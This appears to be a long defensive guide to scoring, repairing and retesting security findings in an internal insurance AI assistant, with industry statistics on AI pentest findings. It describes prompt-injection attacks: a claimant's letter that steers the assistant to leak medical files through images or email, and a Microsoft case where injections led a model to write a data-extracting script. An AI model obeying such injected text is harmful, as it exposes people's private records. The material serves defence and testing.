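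For AIVSS, they give the assistant one point each for acting without approval, control through natural language and unpredictability, and half a point each for tools, context, opacity, memory and identity. The last two features play no part in this attack and score zero. The total is 5.5. They have a working demonstration and no validated defence, so the uplift is 4.0 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 2.1.

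| Method | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 6.0 | Medium (4.0–6.9) |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 8.1 | High (7.0–8.9) |

Both results depend on decisions that competent assessors could make differently. The CVSS score rises to 7.1 (high) if the assessor does not treat repeated tries as a special condition of the attack. The AIVSS score falls to 6.8 (medium) if the assessor counts the existing injection filter as a partial defence.

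The higher score is useful because it draws attention to the agent's powers. OWASP advises that when most of a score comes from the uplift, reducing the agent's autonomy or access will lower the risk more than patching the original flaw. But the formula also narrows the differences between findings. In nine of OWASP's worked examples, the CVSS scores range from 5.3 to 9.4, while the AIVSS scores range only from 8.3 to 10.0. In one of them, an employee poisons the documents behind a public-relations assistant, and the score rises from 5.8 to 8.9. A company that scored all its agent findings this way might rate nearly all of them high or critical, and would still have to decide which to fix first.

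OWASP also cautions against averaging scores or ranking findings by decimal differences. The difference between 5 and 6 may not equal the difference between 9 and 10, so an average has no clear meaning, and assessors should treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 alike. The report should put a plain sentence beside the numbers so that an executive can act on the finding without knowing either formula. An example is "An outsider can obtain medical reports by sending letters, and about one in 17 letters worked in our test."

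### Whether the flaw belongs to the model

Public software flaws receive an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system so that everyone can refer to the same problem. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, published in September 2025, argues that a model should almost never receive one. NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed to produce output as intended, in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. For most attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both, because any model that can be accessed without restriction is open to them.

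NVIDIA compares this with a database that carries out a harmful query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that let the query through. Likewise, if a model file runs malicious code when someone loads it, the flaw is in the format or the loading software. NVIDIA makes one exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training. A poisoned file is a distinct object that reproduces the harmful behaviour, so an identifier could help people avoid it. Even then, NVIDIA thinks supply-chain checks are often the better remedy.

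The argument benefits NVIDIA, which publishes its own models. It is also weaker when two versions of a model differ greatly in how well they resist the same attack, because an identifier could tell customers which version to avoid. Still, the approach works well for the claimant's letter, where the application loads images from any address and places a stranger's text beside confidential files. The insurer can change both without waiting for a better model.

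The insurer built this application for itself, so a public identifier would help nobody else, and the insurer's own reference number is enough. If the cause is in a library or a bought component, the insurer should tell the supplier, who can request a public identifier that all its customers can use.

### Estimating what the testers missed

The insurer hires two teams to test the same system separately. The first finds 12 defects and the second finds 10. Six appear on both lists, so together the teams have found 16 different defects.

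The second team found six of the first team's 12 defects, or half. If it finds half of all defects, its 10 findings are half of the total, so the system has 20 defects and four remain undiscovered. In general, the estimate is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number of defects both found, which here is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

Biologists developed this method to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turned up in the next catch. El-Emam and Laitenberger tested six versions of it in simulated code inspections (*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, 1999). The best for two inspectors was Chapman's correction for small samples, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.4. It also gives an answer when the teams share no findings, where the simple formula would divide by zero.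 With numbers this small, the estimate could be off by about six defects either way even if all its assumptions hold.

The assumptions are that the teams work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. In security testing, the second is usually false. Suppose a system has ten easy defects and 20 hard ones. Each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each finds ten defects on average. They share about 6.6, nearly all of them easy, and the formula gives an estimate of about 15. That is half the true number, because the same 20 defects were hard for both teams to find.

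Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low. If both teams work from the OWASP list, use the same automated agent or test only through the chat window, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance. The estimate also leaves out defects that neither team could have found. If the teams divide the work, for example with one testing the network and the other testing documents, they will share few findings and the estimate will be too high.

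*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that it substantially underestimates the total. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more favourable, partly because they also judged the method by whether it led to the right decision about reinspecting. On that measure, Chapman's version did better than the common practice of never reinspecting.

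The insurer should first make sure that both lists count the same things. The nine leaks in the permissions test had two root causes, so one team could report nine findings where the other reports two, which would make the overlap meaningless. After merging findings by root cause, the insurer can treat the estimate as a rough minimum, so even an estimate of zero would not be a good reason to stop testing. The estimate of four missed defects is a good reason to pay for more testing, preferably by a team with different methods.

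## Fixing defects and testing again

The two teams that tested the insurer's system found 16 defects between them, and the insurer has to decide what to do about each one. It can patch the defect, redesign the part of the system that caused it, remove a capability, monitor for misuse, or accept the risk. These are its decisions on seven of the findings:

| Finding | Choice | Action |
|---|---|---|
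| Scripts can contact outside servers | Patch | Close the network connection |
| The "claims support" group can open medical reports | Patch | Correct the group's membership |
| The assistant can approve tickets | Remove a capability | Take approval rights away from its service account |
| Replies load images from any address | Remove a capability | Show replies as plain text |
| A claimant's letter can influence the tools | Redesign | Separate reading letters from using tools |
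| Nobody notices a claims file going to a stranger | Monitor | Raise an alert if the claim does not name the recipient |
| The index keeps old permissions until its nightly update | Accept for 60 days | Wait for the supplier, with a temporary safeguard |

Removing a capability is often the fastest way to stop a serious attack, because nobody has to predict the model's behaviour first. If the model can reply only in plain text, for example, instructions in a letter can no longer make it send data out through an image, though they could still make it misuse the mail tool. OWASP advises companies to calculate the risk that remains after a fix, which here means working out what else the same letter could make the model do.

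Monitoring works best for reversible damage. The insurer can reopen 60 tickets that the assistant closed by mistake, but it can't recall a medical report, so the email alert is only a stopgap until the redesign is ready.

Many companies accept AI risks in practice, sometimes without consciously deciding to, according to Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025). To make the decision deliberate, someone who can pay for the repair and would be held responsible for the loss should sign for the risk. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 78% of security practitioners expected their own team to be blamed for an AI incident, although such teams rarely control the budget for rebuilding a product. At the insurer, the head of claims signs for the risk from the slow index. Until the acceptance expires, IT will disable an employee's login to the assistant whenever the insurer withdraws that employee's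 access to files. The acceptance ends early if the assistant gains a new tool or a new group of users.

### What Cobalt's figures show about repairs

Customers of Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, had fixed 21% of serious AI findings as of its 2025 report. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyzes Cobalt's data, puts the rate at 38%, still the lowest for any type of test. The rate for programming interfaces was above 75% in 2025, according to SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025), and 77% in 2026, according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, so the gap between them and AI systems narrowed somewhat.

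Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) gives a fix rate of 38.4% for serious AI findings. That leaves 1.6 open for every one fixed, which the report describes as two for every one.

The time to fix a serious AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt's 2025 report on language models calls the 19-day figure a mean, but *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, also from Cobalt, calls it a median, as does the definition in the company's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025). It is probably a median. If it was a mean, the median was probably below 19 days and the slowdown may be worse than it looks, because a few very slow repairs usually pull the mean above the median.

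Cobalt argues that the slowdown is a good sign. It says teams fixed only the easy defects in 2025 and have since moved on to ones that require a new architecture or a supplier's help. This is mathematically possible. If customers fixed 21 of 100 serious findings in the first year and another 17, all slowly, in the second, the median repair time would fall between the 19th and 20th fastest of the 38 repairs. That is close to the slowest of the original 21 and could easily be 36 days.

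But the same numbers could arise without anyone attempting harder work. The median time to fix includes only fixed findings. If a team takes 200 days to fix a finding from January 2025, that finding is missing from the median in a report with data up to early 2025 and appears in the next one as a slow repair. As teams fix old findings, the resolution rate and the median rise together, even if the teams work as before. Testers also found a different mix of defects in the second report. To support its explanation, Cobalt would have to compare findings of the same kind and age, which its figures for AI systems don't do.

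A company can avoid the problem in its own records by grouping findings by the quarter in which testers reported them, then counting how many it had fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days. Cyentia recommends measuring the half-life, which is the time taken to fix half of all serious findings, counting those still open. Across all kinds of tests, the best organisations had a half-life of 10 days, while the slowest tenth had a half-life of 249 days. Customers as a whole have fixed 38% of serious AI findings, so they have not yet reached the halfway point for AI.

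In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the release that announced Cobalt's 2026 report, the company's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low rate mainly to problems inside the models, which customers often cannot fix. NCC Group's testers trace most serious defects to the application around the model. The two may disagree partly because they classify the same defects differently. The insurer cannot stop its rented model from following instructions in a letter, so it could record this as a model problem and wait for a fix. But it can control what the model is able to do after reading the letter.

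### Leaders and practitioners disagree about deadlines

In the same survey, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently meets its repair deadlines, but only 15% of security practitioners agreed. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* reports that 77% of practitioners struggle with the deadlines, compared with 37% of executives.

The executives and practitioners may not work for the same companies, so the survey can't show that any particular executive is wrong. But the test data supports the practitioners. The median organisation takes 39 days to resolve serious findings, while many set a deadline of seven. Executives may also see more flattering numbers. If a dashboard shows the average time for completed repairs, a finding that has been open for a year doesn't affect the average. A list of overdue findings, with the person responsible for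 each, would be harder to misread.

### Why a filter seldom closes an injection finding

The quickest response to the claimant's letter would be a filter that checks incoming text for suspicious instructions or outgoing text for confidential data. Cobalt's 2025 report describes an AI tutor that testers manipulated into producing content unsuitable for its students. The recommended repairs were input checks, output filters and a better system prompt. These may be enough for a tutor that can only write text, but the insurer's assistant can also send email, so a letter that gets past the filter can do as much harm as before.

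Careful wording can get an attack past a filter, as the EchoLeak email showed. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues add in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) that a detector needs an extremely low rate of false alarms. If the insurer's assistant reads 5,000 harmless outside texts a day and the filter blocks 1% of them, handlers lose 50 texts a day, while a real attack might arrive once a month. The insurer would soon loosen the filter, which would help the attacker.

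Output filters have a similar weakness. A program can search for claim numbers or diagnoses, but a model can express the same information in a form the program doesn't recognise. NCC Group warns against using a second language model as the filter, because the attacker's text may manipulate that model too. It regards filters as a supplement, like the firewalls that companies put in front of websites.

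A fixed rule in ordinary code can remove every image from every reply. This completely stops data from leaking through images, because the code doesn't have to judge which ones are dangerous.

### NCC Group's designs

NCC Group recommends designs in which an injection can succeed without doing much harm. It reports that they work in real deployments, but gives no figures.

The gatekeeper is probably the easiest to build. At the insurer, it would work like this:

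1. A handler's request goes to a model that can use tools and reads only trusted text.
2. If the request involves a letter, this model asks the application for a summary without seeing the letter.
3. Ordinary code passes the letter to another model, which has no tools.
4. The code shows the resulting summary to the handler.
5. In the conversation that the tool-using model reads, the code replaces the summary with a placeholder.

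Both roles can use the same underlying model with different permissions. The design is less convenient for the handler, who can't say "do what the letter asks" because the model with the tools never receives the letter's text. It also fails completely if any outsider's text reaches that model, which can easily happen if someone leaves out the placeholder.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes almost the same arrangement, which it calls "dual LLM". In one version, the tool-using model can refer to a result by its label and pass it along, for example into an email, without reading it. The paper warns that an injection in calendar data may still alter the text of an email based on that data, even if it can't change which action the model takes.

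In an orchestration tree, a central model reads the user's request and a list of recent tasks, then passes the work to one of many small models, each limited to a single job. One might read weather data, and another might change a user's account name. The central model never receives their results. If it needs more information to choose between several related jobs, developers can add an intermediate model that reads only data already trusted for those jobs. The tree limits damage better than a gatekeeper because each small model can do very little. However, the central model is still a single point of failure, and developers will keep wanting to pass one small model's output to another. Each exception needs a check that no outsider could have written the text, and somebody has to maintain those checks for years.

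A state machine gives the assistant only the tools for its current task. It can't send mail while reading letters, for example, or open claims while booking leave. Instructions in a letter could still make the model switch states. To guard against this, developers can base every switch on the user's words alone, or they can let the model switch but start each sensitive state without the earlier text and require the user to confirm the action. NCC Group also suggests building each state as its own orchestration tree. State machines suit work with a fixed routine, such as IT support. They are hard to debug when there are many states, and users get frustrated when the assistant can't do something it did a minute ago.

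In all these designs, the tool-using model sometimes needs a fact from the untrusted text. NCC Group's solution is to pass only safe types of data, such as a number or a choice from a list that developers wrote in advance. Ordinary code must check the type, since a model could be tricked into labelling an instruction as a number. A malicious product description can then cause the assistant to suggest buying 40 units instead of 4, but cannot give it a new instruction.

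### What safe data types cost

Jacob and colleagues developed much the same idea and measured its drawbacks on three agents. In each, a model without tools read the untrusted text and returned only numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list. For example, it turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10 for the shopping agent, and emails into a list of possible time slots for the calendar agent.

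| Agent | Tasks completed, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The researchers used one fixed injection per agent, so the zeros alone would be weak evidence. The stronger argument is that a numeric score such as 7 can't contain an instruction. They also kept lists short because a long series of numbers could encode text.

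The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes because a bug report's meaning is largely in its prose, and the model that made the repair never received the report. It worked from details such as the bug's category, file and line numbers, and from a plan that another model had made using those details. The researchers had to do considerable testing to choose the details, and running at least two models adds overhead. False information also still gets through, so a dishonest bug report could send the agent to the wrong file. The 0% result doesn't cover this, because the test counted only whether the agent created the extra file the attacker had asked for.

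### Rebuilding the insurer's assistant

The insurer chooses a gatekeeper with safe data types, since handling letters is closer to scheduling meetings than to fixing bugs. A reading model with no tools receives the letter and only that claim's file. It returns four things to the tool-using model: the kind of letter (from a list of eight), the claim number, any amount requested, and whether documents are attached. The summary goes straight to the handler's screen as plain text.

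The code accepts a claim number only if the sender is registered on that claim. If it checked only that the entry was a number, a claimant could write someone else's, and the assistant might then open the wrong file. If the handler wants to reply, the reading model drafts the text, the code takes the address from the claims database, and the handler presses a send button that the assistant cannot operate.

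Like the letters, many of the 200,000 documents contain text written by outsiders, so the tool-using model is now allowed to search only policy wordings and the staff handbook. When a handler asks for something from a claims file, the reading model answers. This will annoy handlers who used to ask for a comparison and an email in one sentence. The remaining risk is that a letter leads to a false summary or a misleading draft, and the handler believes it.

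### Turning the attack into a regression test

Before the repair, the letter worked in three of 50 attempts. Suppose the insurer had only added a filter and then seen no successes in another 50 attempts. If the filter had no effect and three of the 100 attempts were going to succeed anyway, all three would fall in the first 50 about 12% of the time.

The redesign is much easier to test. The testers send a letter, ask for a summary and search the tool-using model's logged prompt for the letter's text. If they find it, the separation has failed. Because ordinary code handles the letter, one run along each route is more informative than hundreds of attempts to persuade a model. The stored test should also fail on a copy of the old system, because a test that passes there isn't checking the repair.

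*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends repeating such tests whenever the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of search results or a large part of the document collection changes. The new reply can be worded differently from the old one, but it has to respect the same limits, such as never sending a claims file to an unregistered address. The insurer can run the log check after every code change and keep the slow tests, which need hundreds of replies, for changes to the model or prompts. A weekly run is also sensible, in case the supplier has updated the model without notice.

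Zhou also advises companies to decide in advance how they will act on each possible result. The insurer blocks the release if a letter's text appears in the wrong prompt. If misleading summaries increase, the head of claims decides what to do. The insurer also adds a monitoring rule for the letter so that defenders will notice the attack if the repair later fails.

### What a retest has to vary

A developer who knows the original letter can make that letter fail without removing the cause, perhaps by accident. The retest should therefore change:

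- the wording, language and length of the instruction
- its location, such as an attachment, a file name or a calendar title
- the way in, such as the web form or a repair firm's estimate
- the goal, such as changing a ticket instead of sending data
- the timing, with the harmful request coming several questions after the letter

Someone other than the developer should write these variants and withhold some until the repair is finished. The company should also look for the same mistake elsewhere. If one group had the wrong members, an administrator can spend an afternoon checking the other groups that give access to medical files.

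The retest also needs to include harmless letters, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass every attack test. The insurer can have handlers compare the assistant's summaries of the same 100 ordinary letters before and after the repair. Zhou warns that fixed sets of attacks become outdated as models and their use change, so the insurer should keep adding new findings to the collection.

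### When the supplier owns the defect

The insurer bought the slow index and can't change its code. This is common, and many companies know little about the products they buy. In Cobalt's survey, 86% of organisations deploy suppliers' tools without proof of security testing (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*).

The insurer first reproduces the defect with invented documents so that it can send the supplier full evidence without any customer's data. It asks when the repair will be ready, which version will contain it, and how to check other customers' records for signs that anyone has exploited the flaw. The contract helps if it already sets a deadline for serious defects and defines each side's responsibilities during an incident. Cobalt advises companies to define these responsibilities for AI components, and the best time to ask for such terms is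 before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale.

Meanwhile, the insurer limits what the product can reach. Ollmann similarly advises blocking the flawed system's access to data, because suppliers' repairs often come too late. He also recommends continuous testing, which Cobalt sells, but cutting off access costs nothing extra. The insurer could remove the personnel files from the index today, though HR staff would then have to search for them as they did before.

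When the supplier announces a repair, the insurer runs its own test before closing the finding, since the supplier may have repaired a different case. The insurer withdraws an account's access to a marked document and asks about the document a minute later. If the supplier replies that the product works as intended, or the 60 days pass without a repair, the head of claims has to choose again between signing for another period and removing the sensitive folders for good.

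## Pooling findings from many deployments

The insurer's 16 findings all come from one assistant, so the insurer can't use them to learn which defects are common elsewhere, or where to look first when another department builds its own assistant. Several organisations publish records covering many systems, but each organisation counts something different, and their percentages are easy to misread.

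### Microsoft's 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 of the company's generative AI products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products tested since 2021 were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its assistants. About three quarters were systems built around a model, so the record is more useful to a company with an internal deployment than tests of models alone.

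Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from this work:

1. Understand what the system can do and where people use it.
2. Simple attacks are often enough.
3. Red teaming is not the same as running a safety benchmark.
4. Automation helps testers cover more of the risks.
5. Testing still needs human judgement.
6. Harmful content is common but hard to measure.
7. Language models make old security risks worse and add new ones.
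8. Nobody will ever finish securing these systems.

The second lesson is that attackers often don't need gradient-based methods, which use a model's internal mathematics to calculate an input that produces the reply they want. Microsoft's testers found that prompts written by hand often worked as well or better. Gradient-based attacks are also expensive and typically require full access to the model, so a company that rents its model has little reason to pay for testing that uses them.

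The seventh lesson includes a case study of an AI service that processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the service to send requests to internal systems. This defect, called server-side request forgery, could have occurred on any video website. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

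In another operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to find the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A filter in English might have stopped the first step, but the serious damage depended on the system running the model's code with access to private data.

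The other four case studies cover harmful images and text, automated scams, a distressed user and gender stereotypes. Microsoft chose the cases as illustrations, and its team had moved from mostly application security in 2021 towards more tests for harmful content, so the mix of cases doesn't show what share of AI defects concern content. The publication is good evidence that certain attacks work on real products, but it gives no count of defects and so doesn't show how common they are. It also predates most of today's agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), written after a further year of red teaming, revises Microsoft's list of the ways agents fail.

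### NCC Group's claim

NCC Group traces most serious defects to the way models interact with ordinary software, rather than to the models or the code that runs them. It expects security to get much worse unless companies change their designs.

Microsoft's video service and the attack with the generated script both fit this claim. But the claim is hard to test, because most injection findings have a cause on both sides. Two firms that classify these findings differently, as NCC Group and Cobalt seem to, could examine identical systems and publish opposite conclusions.

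NCC Group's clients may also have influenced the result, because a firm hired to test applications will find most of its defects in applications. It would probably see fewer flaws in model servers, such as the unpatched ones in SGLang, although those can be just as serious.

### How serious Cobalt's findings are

Cobalt reports that its testers rated 32% of their findings on AI systems as high risk, compared with 12% of findings across all its tests. The data comes from penetration tests of more than 2,700 organisations, and most of those tests were presumably not of AI systems. Cobalt removed details that could identify its customers before sending the data to the Cyentia Institute for analysis.

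Cobalt's 2025 announcement on Business Wire, *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, describes the 32% as a share of tests, but Cobalt's reports describe it as a share of findings. These are very different quantities, and the reports' version is probably correct.

AI systems can have a higher share of serious findings than other systems even when they have fewer serious defects. Suppose a test of an ordinary website produces 25 findings, 3 of them serious (12%), and a test of an AI assistant produces 6, 2 of them serious (33%). The assistant has the higher share, but the website has more serious defects. Ordinary tests tend to produce many small findings, such as a missing security setting, and AI tests may produce fewer. The share may also be higher for AI systems because testers rate unfamiliar attacks more severely, or because companies pay for AI tests mainly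 where the data is sensitive.

Cobalt argues that inexperience does not explain the gap, because the gap has stayed the same for two years. However, the two sets of data probably overlap, and may share many findings, because the 2025 figures include AI tests back to 2022 and the 2026 report draws on five years of tests. The customers could also be different each year, in which case every year's data would include many systems that nobody had tested before.

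The 2025 report's section on language models also gives rates of serious findings by industry, ranging from 8% to 19.5%. These rates must cover other kinds of test, because rates below 20% cannot average 32%.

### Why prompt injection rose from 11.5% to 37.6%

Cobalt has published two breakdowns of what its testers find in AI systems, one covering 2024 and one drawn from its 2026 data.

| Defect | Share of findings, 2024 | Share of findings, 2026 data | Serious share of these, 2026 data |
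|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 19.4% | Not given | Not given |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% | Not given | Not given |
| Model denial of service | 5.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 4.2% | 6.2% | 28% |
| Overreliance | 2.4% | Not given | Not given |
| Excessive agency | Not given | 4% | 37.5% |
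| Insecure plugin design and model theft | Not given | 0.5% | 50% |

Insecure output handling means an application passes a model's reply to another program without checking it. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves a script on a page, and the script runs in other people's browsers. Overreliance means people trust wrong answers.

Anyone who reuses the 2024 figures should check them against the original chart, because text copied from the report lists the defects in the opposite order to the percentages. This makes overreliance look like the most common defect. Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot* confirms the correct order for the top three.

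The percentages fit totals of about 165 findings for 2024 and 402 for the 2026 data, though multiples of these numbers would also fit. If those totals are right, prompt injection rose from 19 findings to 151, too large a change to be put down to chance. The 50% in the last row would come from only two findings, one of them serious.

The rise has at least three possible explanations, and the first is that the systems changed. More assistants now read outside documents and use tools, so attackers have more places to plant an instruction. But models also became much harder to deceive over this period, which should have reduced the number of successful injections. Excessive agency was not among the seven defects on the 2024 chart, so its appearance now is some evidence that the systems changed, though it accounts for only 16 of the 402 findings (4%).

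The testers probably changed too. In a HackerOne survey, 82% of bug hunters were developing prompt injection skills. Cobalt also advises companies to test AI as a separate discipline instead of adding it to web application tests. Separating the tests could change the percentages even if every system stayed the same. If an application has four SQL injection flaws and four prompt injection flaws, prompt injection will make up half of the findings in a combined test, but it could make up all of the findings in a separate AI test.

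The remaining explanation is that testers changed how they label findings. A tester who makes a model write a harmful script into a web page could call it prompt injection, insecure output handling or cross-site scripting. But insecure output handling fell by only 4.3 percentage points while prompt injection rose by 26.1, and disclosure also rose. Relabelling between prompt injection, insecure output handling and disclosure could therefore explain only a small part of the rise in prompt injection. For relabelling to explain the rest, testers would also have had to relabel many findings that they used to record as ordinary web defects.

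The most likely explanation is that testers look for prompt injection more often and have become better at finding it, and that new kinds of system also account for some of the change. Cobalt could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of tests and the share that found each type of defect at least once. This would also correct for clustering, since one badly written application can contain a dozen SQL injection flaws.

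SQL injection, which the second table doesn't list, could still account for 19.4% of findings, because the shares in that table add up to only about 59%. The severity figures also suggest that ordinary defects still matter. About 32% of the findings listed in the second table were serious. If the overall rate of 32% covers the same data, the unlisted findings must have been serious about as often.

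### What managers fear

For its 2025 report, Cobalt asked 450 security practitioners, managers and executives which AI problems worried their companies most. The most common answer was disclosure of sensitive information (46%), followed by poisoning or theft of data or models (42%), inaccurate data (40%) and leaks of training data (37%), while 30% named prompt injection.

These answers seem to differ sharply from the test results, in which disclosure made up 4.2% of findings and SQL injection was the most common. As Cobalt itself notes, much of the difference arises because the answers describe consequences and the tests record methods. If a tester finds a SQL injection flaw that would expose customers' records, the report lists SQL injection, even though the executive's worry is the leak. The low figure for disclosure is therefore not a reason to worry less about leaks.

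The fear of poisoning is harder to judge because a typical application test doesn't include the training data or the supplier's servers. Testers therefore have few chances to find poisoning or model theft, which is very rare in Cobalt's results. The survey found that practitioners and managers worried more about inaccurate data than leaders did (45% versus 36%), possibly because they work more closely with the systems and see more wrong answers.

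### What incident records add

In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 19% of organisations said they had experienced an AI security incident in the past year, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. Among those that answered yes or no, the rate was about 30%. The real rate could be higher, because some that answered no may have missed an incident.

IBM's annual study surveys companies that have had a data breach. IBM (2025) found that 13% of organisations reported a breach of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), based on 602 breached organisations, found that roughly one in five reported such a breach and 92% of those lacked the controls.

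The 92% means little without a comparison. IBM also reports that 40% of organisations in the 2026 study used access controls on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, about 31% of the organisations without controls had an AI breach, against about 4% of those with controls. That is a large difference, but a company that has just had an AI breach is more likely to call its controls inadequate.

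IBM traces many of the breaches to compromised connections between programs, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services, which supports NCC Group's claim. It's less clear how many, because Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports only that one of these was the entry point in about one in five affected companies. If that figure covers all three causes together, most of the breaches began some other way, but if it applies to each cause separately, the three could account for more than half.

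OWASP's incident records combined public vulnerability databases with a database of harm caused by AI (ReversingLabs, 2026). This probably helps explain why misinformation ranked so high in them, since wrong answers are much more likely to appear in a collection of harms than in a list of software flaws. Improper output handling came last in OWASP's ranking but second in Cobalt's 2026 data, so a company that planned its tests from either list alone would judge this risk poorly.

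Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) counts attempted attacks. Detections of longer malicious prompts, which Check Point associates with instructions hidden in content, rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. This rise is a reason to expect more attacks through documents, but it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or how many detections were false alarms. Check Point also sells security products.

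### Tools that nobody approved

The insurer's testers examined the assistant the company had approved, so they would not have noticed a handler pasting a medical report into a private chatbot account. Security firms call the use of unapproved AI tools shadow AI, and Cobalt found that it caused 44% of the AI incidents in its survey. That amounts to about 8% of the organisations surveyed.

According to the law firm Alston & Bird, IBM also found that incidents involving unauthorised AI use, or shadow AI, had more than doubled in a year. *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* (Callahan, 2026) puts them at 43% of all breaches, up from 20%. Only about a fifth of the organisations IBM studied reported an attack on AI models or applications, so either IBM counts shadow AI separately or the 43% is a share of something smaller than all breaches.

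Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) overstates employees' use of unapproved AI in reporting that it had tripled to 45%. The underlying report, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), describes the 45% as regular users of AI on company devices, "authorized or not". The report's other findings are still worrying: 67% of users reach AI services through non-corporate accounts on their work devices, and source code is the type of data they submit most often.

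A company can look for unapproved AI use by checking which AI services its network traffic goes to, then asking staff why they use them. The insurer may find that handlers went elsewhere because the approved assistant refuses to compare a claim with a letter and draft the reply in one step. In that case, a security fix has increased another risk, and retesting the assistant would not reveal it.

### Counting reports or programmes

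Bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outside researchers for valid reports of defects, are another source of data. HackerOne, which runs such programmes, reported a 210% rise in valid reports of AI defects in the year to June 2025. But the number of programmes covering AI rose by 270%, to 1,121 (HackerOne, 2025), so the number of these reports per programme fell by about 16%.

Reports of prompt injection rose 540% in total and about 73% per programme. Reports of disclosed sensitive information rose 152% in total but fell about 32% per programme, because the number of programmes grew faster than the number of these reports.

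HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) says that total rewards for AI reports rose 339%, which works out at about 42% more per report. The share of surveyed researchers who focused on AI rose from 9% to 19%. With more people looking and higher rewards, some of the increase in AI reports would have happened even if the systems had stayed the same.

The next year's figures are hard to reconcile with these. HackerOne (2026) reports a 222% rise in AI reports over two years. If HackerOne counted them the same way both times, they rose by only about 4% in the second year. That would be a surprising slowdown, so HackerOne may have changed what it counts. The fastest-growing types in the newer report are leaked system prompts, up 557%, and misinformation, up 455%. The 2025 report's chart had neither category, so part of their growth may come from new labels.

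### Who is missing from the data

| Publisher | What it counts | What the count is likely to miss | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its own products, with selected cases | Other companies' systems | Sells AI products |
| NCC Group | Testers' experience, without totals | Systems outside its clients' scope | Sells testing and design advice |
| Cobalt | Findings from paid tests | Companies that don't test | Sells penetration tests |
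| HackerOne | Valid reports from researchers | Systems that outsiders can't reach | Sells bug-bounty programmes and AI tests |
| IBM | Answers from breached organisations | Breaches that nobody noticed | Sells security products |
| OWASP | Public incidents and an expert vote | Incidents that companies keep private | Non-profit, with security firms as sponsors |

The biggest weakness of these figures for the insurer is that none of them separates internal deployments from products for customers. HackerOne's researchers mostly see a company's public systems. An AI assistant for staff has different likely attackers and usually has access to more confidential documents.

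Companies that pay for tests are not a random sample. Some test because a regulator or customer requires it, others because something has already gone wrong. A third of respondents in Cobalt's 2025 survey did not regularly test their AI deployments, so the defects in those deployments are missing from its data. The untested systems could well be less secure than the tested ones, though some may be small experiments with little to steal.

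The scope of a test affects the results more predictably. If a contract excludes the supplier's model, the report will contain no findings about it, and a pooled table will make defects in that model look rare. The table should mark these cases "not tested", but a percentage of findings can't show that. Confidentiality keeps other findings out of the pool, and the few companies that do publish, such as Block, can choose to report an exercise that ended with a successful response.

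The publishers' interests affect which number goes in the headline, as with HackerOne's 210% rise and Verizon's 45%, but they don't make the data false. The most useful check is usually to find the denominator and see whether it grew too.

### Coding findings by root cause

A company with several AI systems can build a better record of its own. It should classify each finding by root cause, because labels such as "prompt injection" describe how the attack worked and often leave out what the developers should change. Microsoft's and Cobalt's published cases illustrate the difference, though the root causes here are inferred from the attack descriptions and recommended fixes.

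| Finding | Usual label | Root cause |
|---|---|---|
| A video service sent requests to internal systems (Microsoft) | Server-side request forgery | An outdated component could reach the internal network |
| A generated script extracted private data (Microsoft) | Prompt injection | Code that an outsider could influence ran with access to private data |
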